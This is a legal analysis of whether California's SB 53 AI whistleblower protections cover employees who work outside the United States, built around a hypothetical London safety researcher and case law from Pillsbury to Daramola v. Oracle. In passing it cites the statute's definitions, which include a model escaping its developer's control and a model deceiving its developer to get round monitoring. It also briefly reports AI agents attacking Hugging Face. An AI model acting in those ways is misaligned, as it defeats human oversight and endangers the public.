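# Whether California's SB 53 protects AI whistleblowers who work outside the United States

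## What SB 53 protects and what it leaves unsaid about place

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the safety of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Most of it covers what AI companies must publish and what they must report to the state. A shorter part, sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the state's Labor Code, bars employers from gagging certain employees who warn of catastrophic risk or punishing them for it. Companies that build these models often have offices abroad, and the law has no provision on whether employees there get the same protection.

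In a hypothetical case, a safety researcher in the London office of a San Francisco AI company tests whether new models can escape the company's control. After the tests go badly, the researcher tells a manager in San Francisco that the next model could escape and cause deaths on a large scale. A month later the company dismisses the researcher. To see what difference London makes, we first need to know what protection the law would give the same person working in San Francisco.

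### Whom the law binds and whom it protects

The duties apply to "frontier developers". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person (legally, this includes a company) who has trained or begun to train a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The ban on retaliation applies to frontier developers whether or not they are large. In late January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as a large one. That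 count is almost a year old and is probably too low now.

On the other side stands the "covered employee", an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and death, injury or property loss results
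- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and the model causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

None of these incidents has to have happened, because the list only determines whose job counts. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, misreads it as a test that an employee's concerns must meet, but is right that the definition leaves out a lot of people. It excludes consultants, external auditors and employees whose work does not involve these incidents. Which employees it covers within a company is unsettled. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, since stolen weights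 are on the list, while a narrow one might include only the safety team or even just part of it. The London researcher, who tests for loss of control, should qualify on either reading.

The Legislature removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025, lists the removal among changes made in response to the bill's opponents. The committee's earlier analysis had described a bill that protected both employees and contractors. The removal matters because AI companies often hire contractors for safety evaluation and red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The Institute thinks that a contractor who works full time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat the arrangement as employment.

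### What a covered employee may report, and to whom

A protected disclosure has one of two subjects. The first is that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" as a result of a catastrophic risk. That last term has a long definition. It means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a foundation model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

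- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Under Section 1107.2, a fall in the value of a company's shares is not property damage.

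Each condition excludes some cases. The Institute observes that a cyberattack directed by a human falls outside the definition, however large it is. Hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents might fall outside it too. But the employee does not have to be right, because Section 1107.1 requires only "reasonable cause to believe". A warning from the London researcher that the model could escape is not enough on its own. Escape is one of the three routes, but the researcher also needs grounds for thinking that an escape could kill or badly injure more than 50 people, or do damage on the billion-dollar scale. A company's lawyers would probably challenge those grounds hardest.

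The second subject is a violation of SB 53's transparency requirements, which an employee can report without estimating deaths. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and refrain from materially false statements about catastrophic risk. In February, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that an outside group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model. A covered employee with reasonable cause to believe the same thing could have reported it under this heading, whether or not the accusation held up.

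Section 1107.1(a) lists four recipients of disclosures: the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the covered employee, and another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. Luskin finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The rest of the act mostly settles this in favor of California's, since covered employees may use the state Attorney General's hotline and the Attorney General must report to the state Legislature on disclosures. The act does not define "federal authority", and both Luskin and the Institute doubt that it includes members of Congress. The list does not include journalists or foreign regulators.

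The researcher in London told a manager. If that manager has authority over the researcher, the third category applies. If not, only the fourth could apply, and only if the manager is also a covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. An email raising concerns with a senior executive who has no safety duties might therefore fall outside every category.

### What a punished employee can get

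The ban on retaliation is awkwardly worded. Section 1107.1(a) forbids a developer to make or enforce a rule, policy or contract that stops a covered employee from reporting "or retaliates against" one who does. Read literally, this bans only retaliatory rules, policies and contracts, so an employer could argue that it doesn't cover a plain dismissal. That argument looks weak. Later subdivisions assume that an employee can sue over an action the developer took against that employee, and the statement by the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, in the Assembly committee's analysis describes a ban on retaliating against employees who disclose.

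Employees can bring these cases themselves. The National Law Review contrasts this with the transparency duties, which only the Attorney General can enforce. Section 1107.1(g) sets out how the proof runs:

1. The employee shows, on a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), that the protected report was a contributing factor in the employer's action. It need not be the main reason.
2. The burden then passes to the developer, which must show by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons.

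In the London case, the timing of the dismissal and a few messages between managers might be enough for the first step. The company would then need strong evidence, such as a plan from before the warning to close the whole team.

The same section lets a court award reasonable attorney's fees to an employee who wins. It also allows injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. A judge must grant appropriate relief once there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. When deciding on temporary relief, the judge must weigh the chilling effect on other covered employees. The order stays in force while the developer appeals, but the developer can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct.

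It is less clear whether an employee can recover money. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), a law-firm commentary, reads the relief as limited to injunctions and attorney's fees. Luskin criticizes the act for not specifying back pay or damages. The Institute expects a successful employee to recover damages, and puts the state's penalty for retaliation at no more than $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaches of the transparency rules. Regulatory Oversight seems to be right on the text of section 1107.1 alone, but section 1107.1(j) makes the section's remedies cumulative with those of every other California law, so an employee can add claims that do carry damages. An employee in London, for example, would have to show that each additional law also covers a job there.

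### What section 1102.5 adds

The most important of those other laws is section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 expressly leaves in force. It covers employees in every industry, whether or not their work involves safety. An employee may report to any government agency, including the police, to a superior, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the matter, and may testify before a public body conducting an inquiry.

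Section 1102.5 requires the employee to have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of law. Before SB 53, this left a serious gap for AI staff, because a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken a rule. The new act narrowed the gap by creating rules that a developer can break. A recruiter or product engineer who learns that the company lied about its risk assessments or failed to report a critical incident can now report that under section 1102.5, and to more agencies than section 1107.1 allows, including the Office of Emergency Services. They still cannot safely report a danger that involves no violation of law, because only covered employees have that protection.

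A lawsuit against xAI illustrates the difference. Devin Kim, an engineer who moved to xAI's safety team in July 2025, says the company fired him that September for warning, among other things, that its Grok model could help people make bombs and bioweapons. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, 2026), which his lawyers filed in Santa Clara County on June 9, relies on section 1102.5, so it has to connect each warning to a law or policy: a federal statute on distributing information about weapons, state consumer protection rules, a state policy against discriminatory AI. Section 1107.1 would have let a covered employee plead the danger itself if it met the definition of catastrophic risk. Kim could not use that section because xAI fired him two weeks before the governor signed the bill. The case also does not bear on staff abroad, since Kim lived in Mountain View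 and worked in Palo Alto.

### The missing words about place

None of the relevant definitions specifies a location. A frontier developer is a person who has trained a model above the threshold, in any country. It need not be a California company or have its headquarters there. A covered employee is an employee with certain responsibilities, wherever they work. Catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage, but the people need not live in California and the property need not be there. Section 1107.1(a) refers to a danger to "the public health or safety" without adding a phrase such as "of this state".

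SB 53 does refer to place in some peripheral provisions. Developers must give covered employees notice of their rights, which they can do by posting it in any workplace they maintain, and another clause covers which county's court may hear a request for an injunction. Neither provision defines who is protected. The committee's long list of changes that narrowed the bill includes removing contractors, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It has no entry on employees outside California or the United States.

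California's lawmakers sometimes write a geographical condition into an AI law. The summary at the head of SB 53, for example, mentions an existing statute on training data that applies to AI systems developers make publicly available to Californians. SB 53 has no similar condition, which could mean that the Legislature wanted no such limit or that it never considered staff in other countries. Courts presume that state statutes do not govern events outside the state, which weighs against the London researcher.

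The Institute for Law & AI offers a different test. It says the whistleblower rules govern only employees whose employment contract is under California law, because the rules are part of the Labor Code. It cites no authority for this, and sections 1107 to 1107.2 contain no such condition. The test would also, oddly, cover a researcher in London whose contract named California law but not a colleague in San Francisco whose contract named Delaware law.

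### Since January 2026

No court has yet decided whether section 1107.1 covers work done abroad. As of early December 2026, there were no known lawsuits under the section by any worker, in California or elsewhere, and no known amendments to the whistleblower sections. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* lists section 1107.1 as last updated on January 1, 2026, though commercial copies of statutes can be out of date. The Attorney General has issued no known guidance on who counts as a covered employee or on staff abroad.

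The California Attorney General's Office also served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026, over incidents that included an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November it sued. The caption of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53.

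Starting January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must report annually to the Legislature and the governor on the disclosures from covered employees that the office has reviewed. These reports should provide the first official information on how employees use the act's protections. The figures will be anonymous and aggregated, and the disclosures are exempt from California's public records law. The act does not require a breakdown by country, so the reports may not show whether anyone outside the United States has tried to use its protections.

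## How California courts decide whether a state law reaches work done elsewhere

California courts have been deciding for more than a century whether state laws cover events outside the state. The leading cases concern an injured salmon worker, a manipulated share price, and the pay of boat crews, software instructors and flight attendants. None involves AI or a whistleblower, but most of the laws at issue, like SB 53, had no wording about where they applied, so the courts had to work that out by other means.

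### The presumption and its two reasons

In 1914 Oscar Anderson agreed in San Francisco to work a season for the North Alaska Salmon Company, which had its main office in the city but packed its fish in Alaska. He was injured in Alaska, and California's Industrial Accident Commission awarded him compensation. The California Supreme Court first upheld the award, then reheard the case and annulled it.

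In *North Alaska Salmon Co. v. Pillsbury*, Sloss (1916) wrote for the court that a state may have the power to make laws about its citizens' affairs elsewhere, but courts presume that its legislature did not mean to use it. An employee can overcome this presumption if the legislature clearly expressed the opposite intention, or if a court can reasonably infer it "from the language of the act or from its purpose, subject matter or history". A statute can therefore apply outside California without expressly saying so.

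Nothing in the compensation act showed that it covered Anderson's injury in Alaska. The section that created the right to compensation did not say where the injury had to happen, and because courts presume that a state law applies only within the state, that omission favored the employer. The court also noted that compensation under the act replaced every other liability the employer might have. If the act had applied in Alaska, it would have eliminated any remedy Alaska's own legislature had provided for accidents there, and the court would not assume that California had attempted this. Some neighboring provisions, on safety rules and accident investigations, expressly applied only to California.

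The later cases give two reasons for the presumption. Legislatures usually have domestic matters in mind when they write laws, and courts want to avoid unintended conflicts with other governments. In Sloss, the court relied mostly on the second reason. That reason seems at least as strong when the other government is foreign, since British employment law may differ from California's much more than Nevada's does.

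The court's change of mind also bears on the Institute for Law & AI's suggestion that SB 53 protects only employees whose contracts are under California law. The first decision for Anderson rested on a similar idea. He had made his contract in San Francisco, so the compensation law became part of it and covered him in Alaska. On rehearing, the court called that view untenable. It reasoned that a compulsory statute attaches duties to the relationship between employer and employee, whatever their contract says, and that the contract matters only because it creates the relationship. The court allowed that laws the parties opt into might work differently, but SB 53 is not such a law.

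By the time the court annulled Anderson's award, the Legislature had already changed the law. In 1915 it gave the commission jurisdiction over injuries outside California if the worker lived in the state and had been hired there. The court took this as some sign that legislators had not thought the original act went so far. The change also shows that the Legislature needs few words to cover work elsewhere. In *Alaska Packers Assn. v. Industrial Acc. Com* (1934), the California Supreme Court upheld an award to Juan Palma, a foreign worker who did not live in California and had signed on aboard a steamer in San Francisco harbor in 1932 for the salmon canning season. The US Supreme Court also upheld the award, and Stone wrote that Alaska's statute could not stop California's courts from applying California law, so the state had the power to cover such work all along.

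### When the wrongful act happens in California

The presumption has a limit that employees abroad will want to use. In *Diamond Multimedia Systems, Inc. v. Superior Court* (1999), the California Supreme Court quoted the 1916 rule but held that it did not apply. Investors had accused Diamond Multimedia of manipulating its share price with false and misleading statements. Some of them had bought or sold their shares outside California, and Adobe argued in a friend-of-the-court brief that the presumption barred their claims.

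The majority disagreed. In its view, courts presume that a statute does not forbid conduct elsewhere, but that presumption has never barred an injured person from recovering for an unlawful act committed in California. The court gave the example of people hurt in other places by defective products that California companies made. In Anderson's case, by contrast, everything that mattered had happened in Alaska. The court also saw no danger of conflict with other governments, because California was regulating only what people did in California.

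Two justices dissented. Justice Brown thought the state's securities law had never applied to sales elsewhere, and quoted a letter in which its main drafter conceded that "California cannot rule the United States". The majority's reading fits the wording better. The ban on manipulation covers acts "in this state", while the section on lawsuits lets anyone who traded at an affected price sue, without mentioning where they traded. But this is also a reason for caution in applying the decision to employment laws, few of which separate the forbidden act from the injured person so clearly.

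On this reasoning, the London researcher could argue that the company retaliated in San Francisco and that only the harm occurred in London. The argument depends on which act a court treats as the violation, and the case against Oracle bears on that question.

### Boat crews in the Santa Barbara Channel

Before *Sullivan v. Oracle*, the court had warned against using the state's border to decide where its laws apply. Two shipping firms carried workers and supplies from the coast to oil platforms in the Santa Barbara Channel. Their crews lived in California, were on duty 12 hours a day and earned a flat daily rate. The firms argued that the state's wage orders, which require overtime pay, did not cover the middle of the channel because federal law puts it outside California. In *Tidewater Marine Western, Inc. v. Bradshaw*, Chin (1996) wrote for a unanimous court that state law puts the whole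 channel inside California, so the crews were working in the state.

That was enough to decide the case, but the court also considered work that is actually done outside California. Chin wrote that nothing prevents a state from regulating conduct beyond its borders, and that the Legislature might have wanted the wage orders to protect Californians who leave the state for part of a working day and return at night. It might also have wanted to exclude nonresidents whose out-of-state employers send them into California for a few hours. The court therefore declined to hold that the orders cover all work inside California, or that they never cover work outside it.

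### The Oracle instructors

Oracle, a software company then headquartered in Redwood Shores, California, employed instructors who taught customers to use its products. Three of them, Donald Sullivan and Deanna Evich of Colorado and Richard Burkow of Arizona, worked mainly in their home states, but Oracle also sent them around the country. Between 2001 and 2004, Sullivan worked 74 days in California, Evich 110 and Burkow 20.

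For years Oracle paid its instructors no overtime, on the view that they were teachers and therefore exempt. After they sued, it reclassified them and began to pay. Most of the claims ended in a settlement, but not those of the instructors who lived outside California. A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, found no California precedent that settled their case, so it sent the state's highest court three questions. The California Supreme Court's *Sullivan v. Oracle Corp* (2011) answered them as follows:

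1. Does California's Labor Code require overtime pay for work these instructors did in California? Yes.
2. Does the state's unfair competition law also apply to that work? Yes.
3. Does the unfair competition law apply to overtime they worked in other states, if the employer broke the federal overtime law? No, not on that basis alone.

The court based its first answer mainly on the text. The overtime law covers "any work" over the limit and "any employee", and a general provision of the Labor Code extends the state's protections to everyone employed in California. The Legislature made an exception for visiting workers of some out-of-state employers in the workers' compensation law, but made none in the overtime law. The court also reasoned that if visiting workers had no right to California overtime, companies would have an incentive to bring them in to replace local staff. The second answer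 followed easily, because the unfair competition law lets people sue over business practices that another law forbids, including failure to pay overtime.

### Why the decision at headquarters was not enough

The third question comes closest of any in these cases to the London researcher's position, because it concerns people working outside California for a California company. The instructors had already settled their timely federal claims. They turned to the unfair competition law because its four-year deadline would have let them recover a year of overtime that the federal deadline had cut off.

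The California Supreme Court found nothing in the wording or history of the unfair competition law to suggest that the Legislature wanted it to operate outside the state, so the presumption applied in full. The court then had to decide whether the instructors were asking it to apply the law outside the state. They pointed out that Oracle had decided, mostly at its California headquarters, to treat them as exempt. That decision was the only relevant event in California among the facts both sides had agreed on.

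The court held that making the decision in California was not enough. A company that adopts a mistaken policy on who gets overtime breaks the law only when it fails to pay overtime that is due. Although the company made the mistaken decision in Redwood Shores, the violation was its failure to pay overtime for work done in other states. The instructors had cited two earlier cases in which California law protected customers elsewhere. The court distinguished both because the companies in those cases had made misleading statements from California, and those statements were themselves unlawful.

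The court said the law might conceivably have applied if Oracle had paid, or underpaid, the wages in California, but the agreed facts did not cover where payment took place and the court refused to guess. It found that Oracle's decision at its California headquarters was not itself illegal, but it did not rule out that other decisions made at a California headquarters could bring work done elsewhere under state law.

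It is harder to say where a retaliatory dismissal took place. If a manager in San Francisco decides to punish the London researcher and the human resources department in London dismisses the researcher a week later, the violation could be the decision, the dismissal or both. Employees and employers have argued over where the wrong took place in cases such as *Campbell v. Arco Marine* and *Saberin v. Alation*.

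### The test for conflicting laws

Oracle also argued that the laws of Colorado and Arizona should govern its instructors even while they worked in California. Whether a statute covers a situation is one question, and which law wins when two jurisdictions both have a claim is another. California courts answer the second with a three-step method called governmental interest analysis:

1. The court compares the laws of the jurisdictions involved on the particular issue, to see whether they differ.
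2. If they do, it examines what interest each jurisdiction has in applying its own law to these facts, and whether there is a true conflict.
3. If there is, it applies the law of the jurisdiction whose interest would suffer more if its law gave way.

The three states' overtime laws differed. California required extra pay after 8 hours in a day or 40 in a week. Colorado required it after 12 hours in a day or 40 in a week. Arizona had no overtime law, so only the federal 40-hour rule applied there.

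At the second step, the California Supreme Court doubted that there was any real conflict. Colorado's rules covered only work within its own boundaries, and neither state had shown any interest in overtime worked elsewhere. Oracle replied that both states extend their workers' compensation laws to some injuries outside their borders. The court took this as proof that they knew how to write a law with that reach and had not done so for overtime. Oracle also argued that both states had an interest in sparing their businesses costly regulation. The court said a state can pursue that interest within its own borders but cannot shield a company from California's rules on work done in California.

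The court still went through the third step in case there was a conflict. It concluded that refusing to apply California's overtime law would completely defeat the law's purposes for these workers, while applying it would barely affect Colorado's and Arizona's interests.

For the researcher in London, a court would reach this analysis only after deciding that SB 53 covers the job, and the facts would be less favorable to applying California law than they were in *Sullivan*. California law prevailed easily in that case because the work was done in California. The United Kingdom could make the same argument for applying its own law to work done in London.

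Oracle also suggested that a standard rule on which state's law governs an employment contract might be relevant. The court said the rule had nothing to do with the case, because employees cannot sign away their right to overtime. This answer, much like the one that favored Anderson's employer in 1916, is a second difficulty for the Institute's contract test.

### Ward v. United Airlines: which connections count?

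In *Sullivan*, the court warned that its answer on overtime might not apply to other rules, such as those on pay stubs. It decided a case about pay stubs nine years later.

Charles Ward, a pilot, and Felicia Vidrio and Paul Bradley, flight attendants, lived in California and worked for United Airlines, a Delaware corporation with headquarters in Illinois. They complained that their wage statements violated section 226 of the Labor Code by giving a post office box instead of a street address and leaving out their hours and hourly rates. They worked mostly outside California and did not do most of their work in any one state. United won in the trial courts, and the Ninth Circuit again asked the California Supreme Court for help.

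United relied on the presumption that California statutes do not apply outside the state. The crew members relied on the presumption that a California statute normally covers everything that happens inside the state, and argued that they lived and received their pay there. Kruger (2020), writing for a unanimous court in *Ward v. United Airlines, Inc*, found both sides partly right. A job that crosses borders has elements inside and outside California, so asking whether the law applies inside or outside the state cannot settle the matter. The better question is "what kinds of California connections will suffice" to trigger the particular law, and connections that are enough for one statute may not be enough for another.

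Section 226 did not state its geographical scope, so the court looked at other evidence. Wage statements are meant to let employees check that they were paid correctly for their work, which suggested that the place of the work should matter most. The statement also covers a whole pay period, usually about two weeks, and the law appears to expect a single document for it, rather than separate statements under the rules of each state where the employee worked. The court concluded that section 226 applies if the employee's principal place of work is in California, and that anyone who works there most of the time meets this test.

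United wanted the court to stop there, which would have left its crews with no state's protection. But legislators had passed the law in 1943 at the request of railroad employees, whose paychecks showed only the net amount, and a rule that excluded people who travel for a living would have excluded the workers who had asked for it. So the court added a second part. Section 226 also covers employees who do not work mainly in any one state, as long as they do some work in California and have their base of work operations there, meaning the place where they report to begin work. California already used much the same test for unemployment insurance.

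The court rejected the other connections that Ward proposed, including where employees live, receive their pay and pay their taxes. Ward also argued, citing *Diamond Multimedia*, that the law should apply wherever the employer's unlawful conduct took place. There was no evidence that United issued its statements in California, and Kruger called the idea "hopelessly indeterminate" for section 226 and similar wage and hour protections, because a company might decide on the contents of a statement in one state, prepare it in another and send it to a third.

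That passage will help an employer argue that a decision made in San Francisco matters little. It is weaker support outside pay disputes, though, because an identifiable person usually orders a dismissal.

The court said in a footnote that its conclusions were specific to section 226 and would not necessarily apply to the laws on minimum wages, equal pay or harassment. A ban on retaliation is more like harassment law than like section 226's rules on wage statements. Elsewhere in the opinion, Kruger described the test more broadly, as limiting a California employment statute to cases where California has a more significant relationship to the work than any other state does. A company could quote that sentence as a general rule, but the footnote states more directly what the court decided.

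### Oman v. Delta and what came after

On the same day, the court decided a companion case, *Oman v. Delta Air Lines, Inc* (Kruger, 2020), about flight attendants at Delta, which is based in Georgia. The attendants who sued had spent between 2.6% and 14% of their working time in California. One of them, Dev Oman, lived in New York and was based at an airport there. He asked for California-style wage statements only for the hours he worked on the ground in California. The court refused because employees would then face a "blizzard" of partial statements from every state they landed in. The test for section 226, the wage statement law, also governs section 204, on how often employers must pay wages, because the two sections work together. A company cannot avoid section 226 by putting its headquarters elsewhere, so Delta's location made no difference. The court did not decide how far the minimum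 wage law reaches, because Delta's pay met the minimum anyway.

The opinion also keeps the 1916 presumption, but the presumption no longer decides by itself whether a law covers a job with ties to several places. Kruger wrote that because legislators usually have domestic conditions in mind, a claim needs some degree of connection between its subject and California. The presumption has more force against someone whose work is entirely abroad, and a federal appeals court relied on it in *Daramola v. Oracle*, which concerned a whistleblower in Canada.

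Holland & Knight, a law firm that represents employers, complained in *Twin Decisions Impact Employers with Workforces in – or Traveling to – California* (2020) that the rulings left unresolved when employers must pay wages that comply with California law, and warned that they might extend more of the state's protections to occasional visitors. The law firm Severson describes a later decision that applied the two rulings to seamen who sailed from a California port to offshore oil platforms. The seamen lived in other states and their employer was in Louisiana, but they did most of their work in California and reported there, so the state's wage and hour laws covered them. The court seems to have applied the test to wage laws in general, not just to the two sections that the Supreme Court had considered.

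### The questions for any other statute

A court that has to place a new statute on the map would probably ask:

- Do the words of the statute, or of its neighbors, tie it to a place? The answer can be ambiguous. In 1916 the court took limits in neighboring sections as a hint that the whole act stopped at the border, while in *Diamond Multimedia* it took such limits as proof that the Legislature had left them out of other sections on purpose.
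- Which act does the statute forbid, and where did the employer commit it?
- What did the Legislature want to prevent, and does that depend on where the employee works, where the employer makes its decisions or where the harm would fall?
- Whom did legislators have in mind when they passed it?
- Would a narrow reading leave some workers with no protection at all, or a broad one subject an employer to rules that conflict?
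- If the statute does apply and another jurisdiction's law differs, whose interest would suffer more from giving way?

The court has not ranked the first five, and they can support different conclusions. The last arises only if the employee has won on the others.

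## The view that the employee must work in California

Employers can argue that California's whistleblower laws don't protect the London researcher because they protect only people who work in California. The argument is that such a law protects an employment relationship, that the relationship is located where the employee does the job, and that a statute that doesn't mention foreign jobs doesn't cover them. Under this view, it doesn't matter if a manager in San Francisco ordered the dismissal or if the danger the employee reported threatened Californians.

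The US Department of Labor's Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals in whistleblower cases, took this position on federal law in *Hu v. PTC* (2019). It called the employee's permanent or principal worksite the key factor. It said that punishing someone who works abroad does not become a domestic matter just because the misconduct happened in the United States or affected American securities markets, or because someone in the United States decided on the punishment. Proskauer's *SOX and Dodd-Frank's Whistleblower Provisions Do Not Apply To Individual Employed Abroad* (2022), a commentary from a law firm that defends employers, concluded that employees who live and work abroad cannot use the two main federal laws that protect whistleblowers on securities fraud.

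SB 53 is a state law, so none of this applies to it directly. But in *Daramola v. Oracle*, federal courts applied the same reasoning to section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute.

### A project manager in Montreal

Tayo Daramola, a Canadian citizen, lived in Montreal and worked remotely for Oracle Canada, a wholly owned subsidiary of the California software company in the *Sullivan* case. Canadian law governed his contract. In July 2017 he became lead project manager for Campus Store Solution, an online service for college bookstores, at institutions in Texas, Utah and Washington. His supervisors were in the United States, and he submitted his hours to Oracle America, another subsidiary.

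Daramola came to believe that Oracle was defrauding the colleges, because he thought it could not deliver the features it had promised, at least at the agreed price. He reported this to Oracle America and to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to his complaint, he then lost his post as project manager. A supervisor at Oracle America offered him another project on the same product, withdrew the offer when he again refused to take part in fraud, and lowered his performance rating. Daramola resigned in a letter to Oracle Canada's human resources department in Montreal.

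He sued Oracle America and several of its employees in a federal court in California, relying on section 1102.5 and two federal laws, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The case never reached trial. The courts had to decide whether, assuming his account was true, these laws covered him.

In *Daramola v. Oracle America, Inc* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected whistleblower claims by an Oracle employee in Canada. The judge noted that Daramola did not claim to have worked, been paid or been punished in California. His complaint linked his job to the state only through Oracle's corporate structure. On the federal claims, the judge found the Labor Department's worksite reasoning persuasive, and held that the state claims failed for the same reason. The judge did not allow Daramola to file a fourth version of his complaint.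 Daramola had said in a late declaration that Oracle asked him to work in New York part of the time, but the judge still considered him a Canadian employee living in Canada.

### The federal two-step test

Daramola appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which ruled against him in February 2024 in an unsigned opinion, *Daramola v. Oracle America, Inc* (2024). Most of the opinion concerns the two federal laws. Federal courts use a two-step test to decide whether an act of Congress covers events abroad:

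1. Has Congress "affirmatively and unmistakably" instructed that this provision applies to foreign conduct? If so, a claim can go ahead even if everything happened in another country.
2. If not, what is the provision's "focus", meaning the conduct it regulates or the people and interests it protects? If the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States, the claim is domestic and can go ahead. If it took place abroad, the claim fails, whatever else happened in the United States.

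At the first step, the court found no such instruction in either law's ban on retaliation. Other provisions of both laws expressly cover some conduct abroad, so Congress evidently knew how to write that coverage into a law.

At the second step, the court decided that the Sarbanes-Oxley provision focuses on protecting employees from retaliation in their employment, so it asked where Daramola's employment relationship was located. He had American supervisors, colleagues and customers, he used Oracle's servers in the United States, and his employer had an American parent company. But he was a Canadian who lived in Canada, worked for a Canadian company and had agreed to a contract under Canadian law. The court held that these Canadian features together outweighed the American ones.

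This differs slightly from the Labor Department's test. The court gave the worksite great weight, but it also considered the employer's nationality and the law governing the contract.

### Three earlier losses

The Ninth Circuit relied on decisions by three other federal appeals courts. In *Carnero v. Boston Scientific* (2006), an Argentine citizen worked for the Argentine and Brazilian subsidiaries of a Delaware company. He argued that he often traveled to Massachusetts to meet supervisors and that employees there had extensive control over his work. The First Circuit held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not cover him, because he lived in South America and foreign companies employed him directly.

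*Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens* (2014) had even weaker links to the United States. Liu, a citizen and resident of Taiwan, worked for the Chinese subsidiary of Siemens, a German company whose shares traded in New York. Liu sued under Dodd-Frank, and the Second Circuit found the facts so clearly foreign that it did not need to identify the law's focus.

The third case, *Garvey* (2022), is the worst for the London researcher. The employee was an American who worked for the US bank Morgan Stanley in Tokyo and then in Hong Kong. He warned superiors in New York that colleagues might be breaking American securities law, and traveled there to help with the company's investigation. He said that people in the United States then orchestrated the bank's retaliation against him. The D.C. Circuit held that his employment was still in Hong Kong despite these ties to the United States. If a California court read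 SB 53 the same way, proving that a manager in San Francisco ordered the dismissal would not help the researcher.

### Logging in to California

Daramola's main argument was that he had in effect worked in California, because he did his job through Oracle's web servers there. The Ninth Circuit said no court had accepted this argument under either federal law. It reasoned that if logging in were enough, the presumption against applying a law abroad would mean almost nothing, because so many connections run to and through American servers. It called the same argument "plainly insufficient" under California law.

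AI safety staff abroad could make a similar argument. A researcher in London who tests a model probably runs it on remote servers, and the weights and test results may be stored in California. But the Ninth Circuit's answer is convincing, and a state court would probably agree. If the location of the servers decided the matter, the researcher could gain or lose protection whenever the company moved its computing to another data center.

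A more natural argument is that the researcher's work is for California, wherever the computers are, since the researcher may spend every day on a model that colleagues in San Francisco are building. In *McPherson v. EF Intercultural Foundation* (2020), a dispute over vacation pay, the California Court of Appeal rejected a similar argument, that the state's labor laws cover a nonresident's work outside California when that work is "focused on activities and people actually in California". Both courts in Daramola's case cited *McPherson*.

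*McPherson* carries more weight than *Daramola* in California's trial courts, because published decisions of the state's Court of Appeal bind them. But *McPherson* was a pay case, decided shortly before *Ward*, which requires courts to analyze each statute separately. It makes sense to ask where the employee worked when applying a vacation pay law, because the work earns the vacation, but a ban on retaliation prohibits conduct by the employer, which may occur elsewhere.

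### What Daramola settles about state law

Employers' advisers have read the ruling broadly. Proskauer's *Daramola v. Oracle Am., Inc* (2024) treats it as a holding on both the state and federal statutes. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, gave its article an even broader title, *Whistleblower Protections Unavailable Outside US*, though the article adds that courts must look at the context of each case. The Ninth Circuit was more cautious. It said it was deciding only this case on these facts, and it left open the possibility of protection for employees abroad whose work is closely intertwined with an American parent company.

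The ruling also carries less weight on California law than on federal law, because a federal court applying a state statute predicts what the state's own courts would do, and those courts are free to disagree. The Ninth Circuit asked the California Supreme Court to answer the state-law questions in *Sullivan* and *Ward*, but in *Daramola* it decided the point itself in a few sentences.

Those sentences start from the claim that the federal reasoning "disposes of" the state claims too, but the two tests are different. The federal test requires an unmistakable instruction from Congress before a law can apply to purely foreign conduct. California's presumption is easier to overcome, since a court can infer a wider reach. The Ninth Circuit quoted California's rule and said that Daramola's state claims did not overcome it, without discussing the purpose or history of section 1102.5. It did not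 cite *Ward* in this passage. It also counted Daramola's Canadian contract against him on the federal claims, whereas the California Supreme Court in *Sullivan* gave no weight to the usual rule on which law governs an employment contract.

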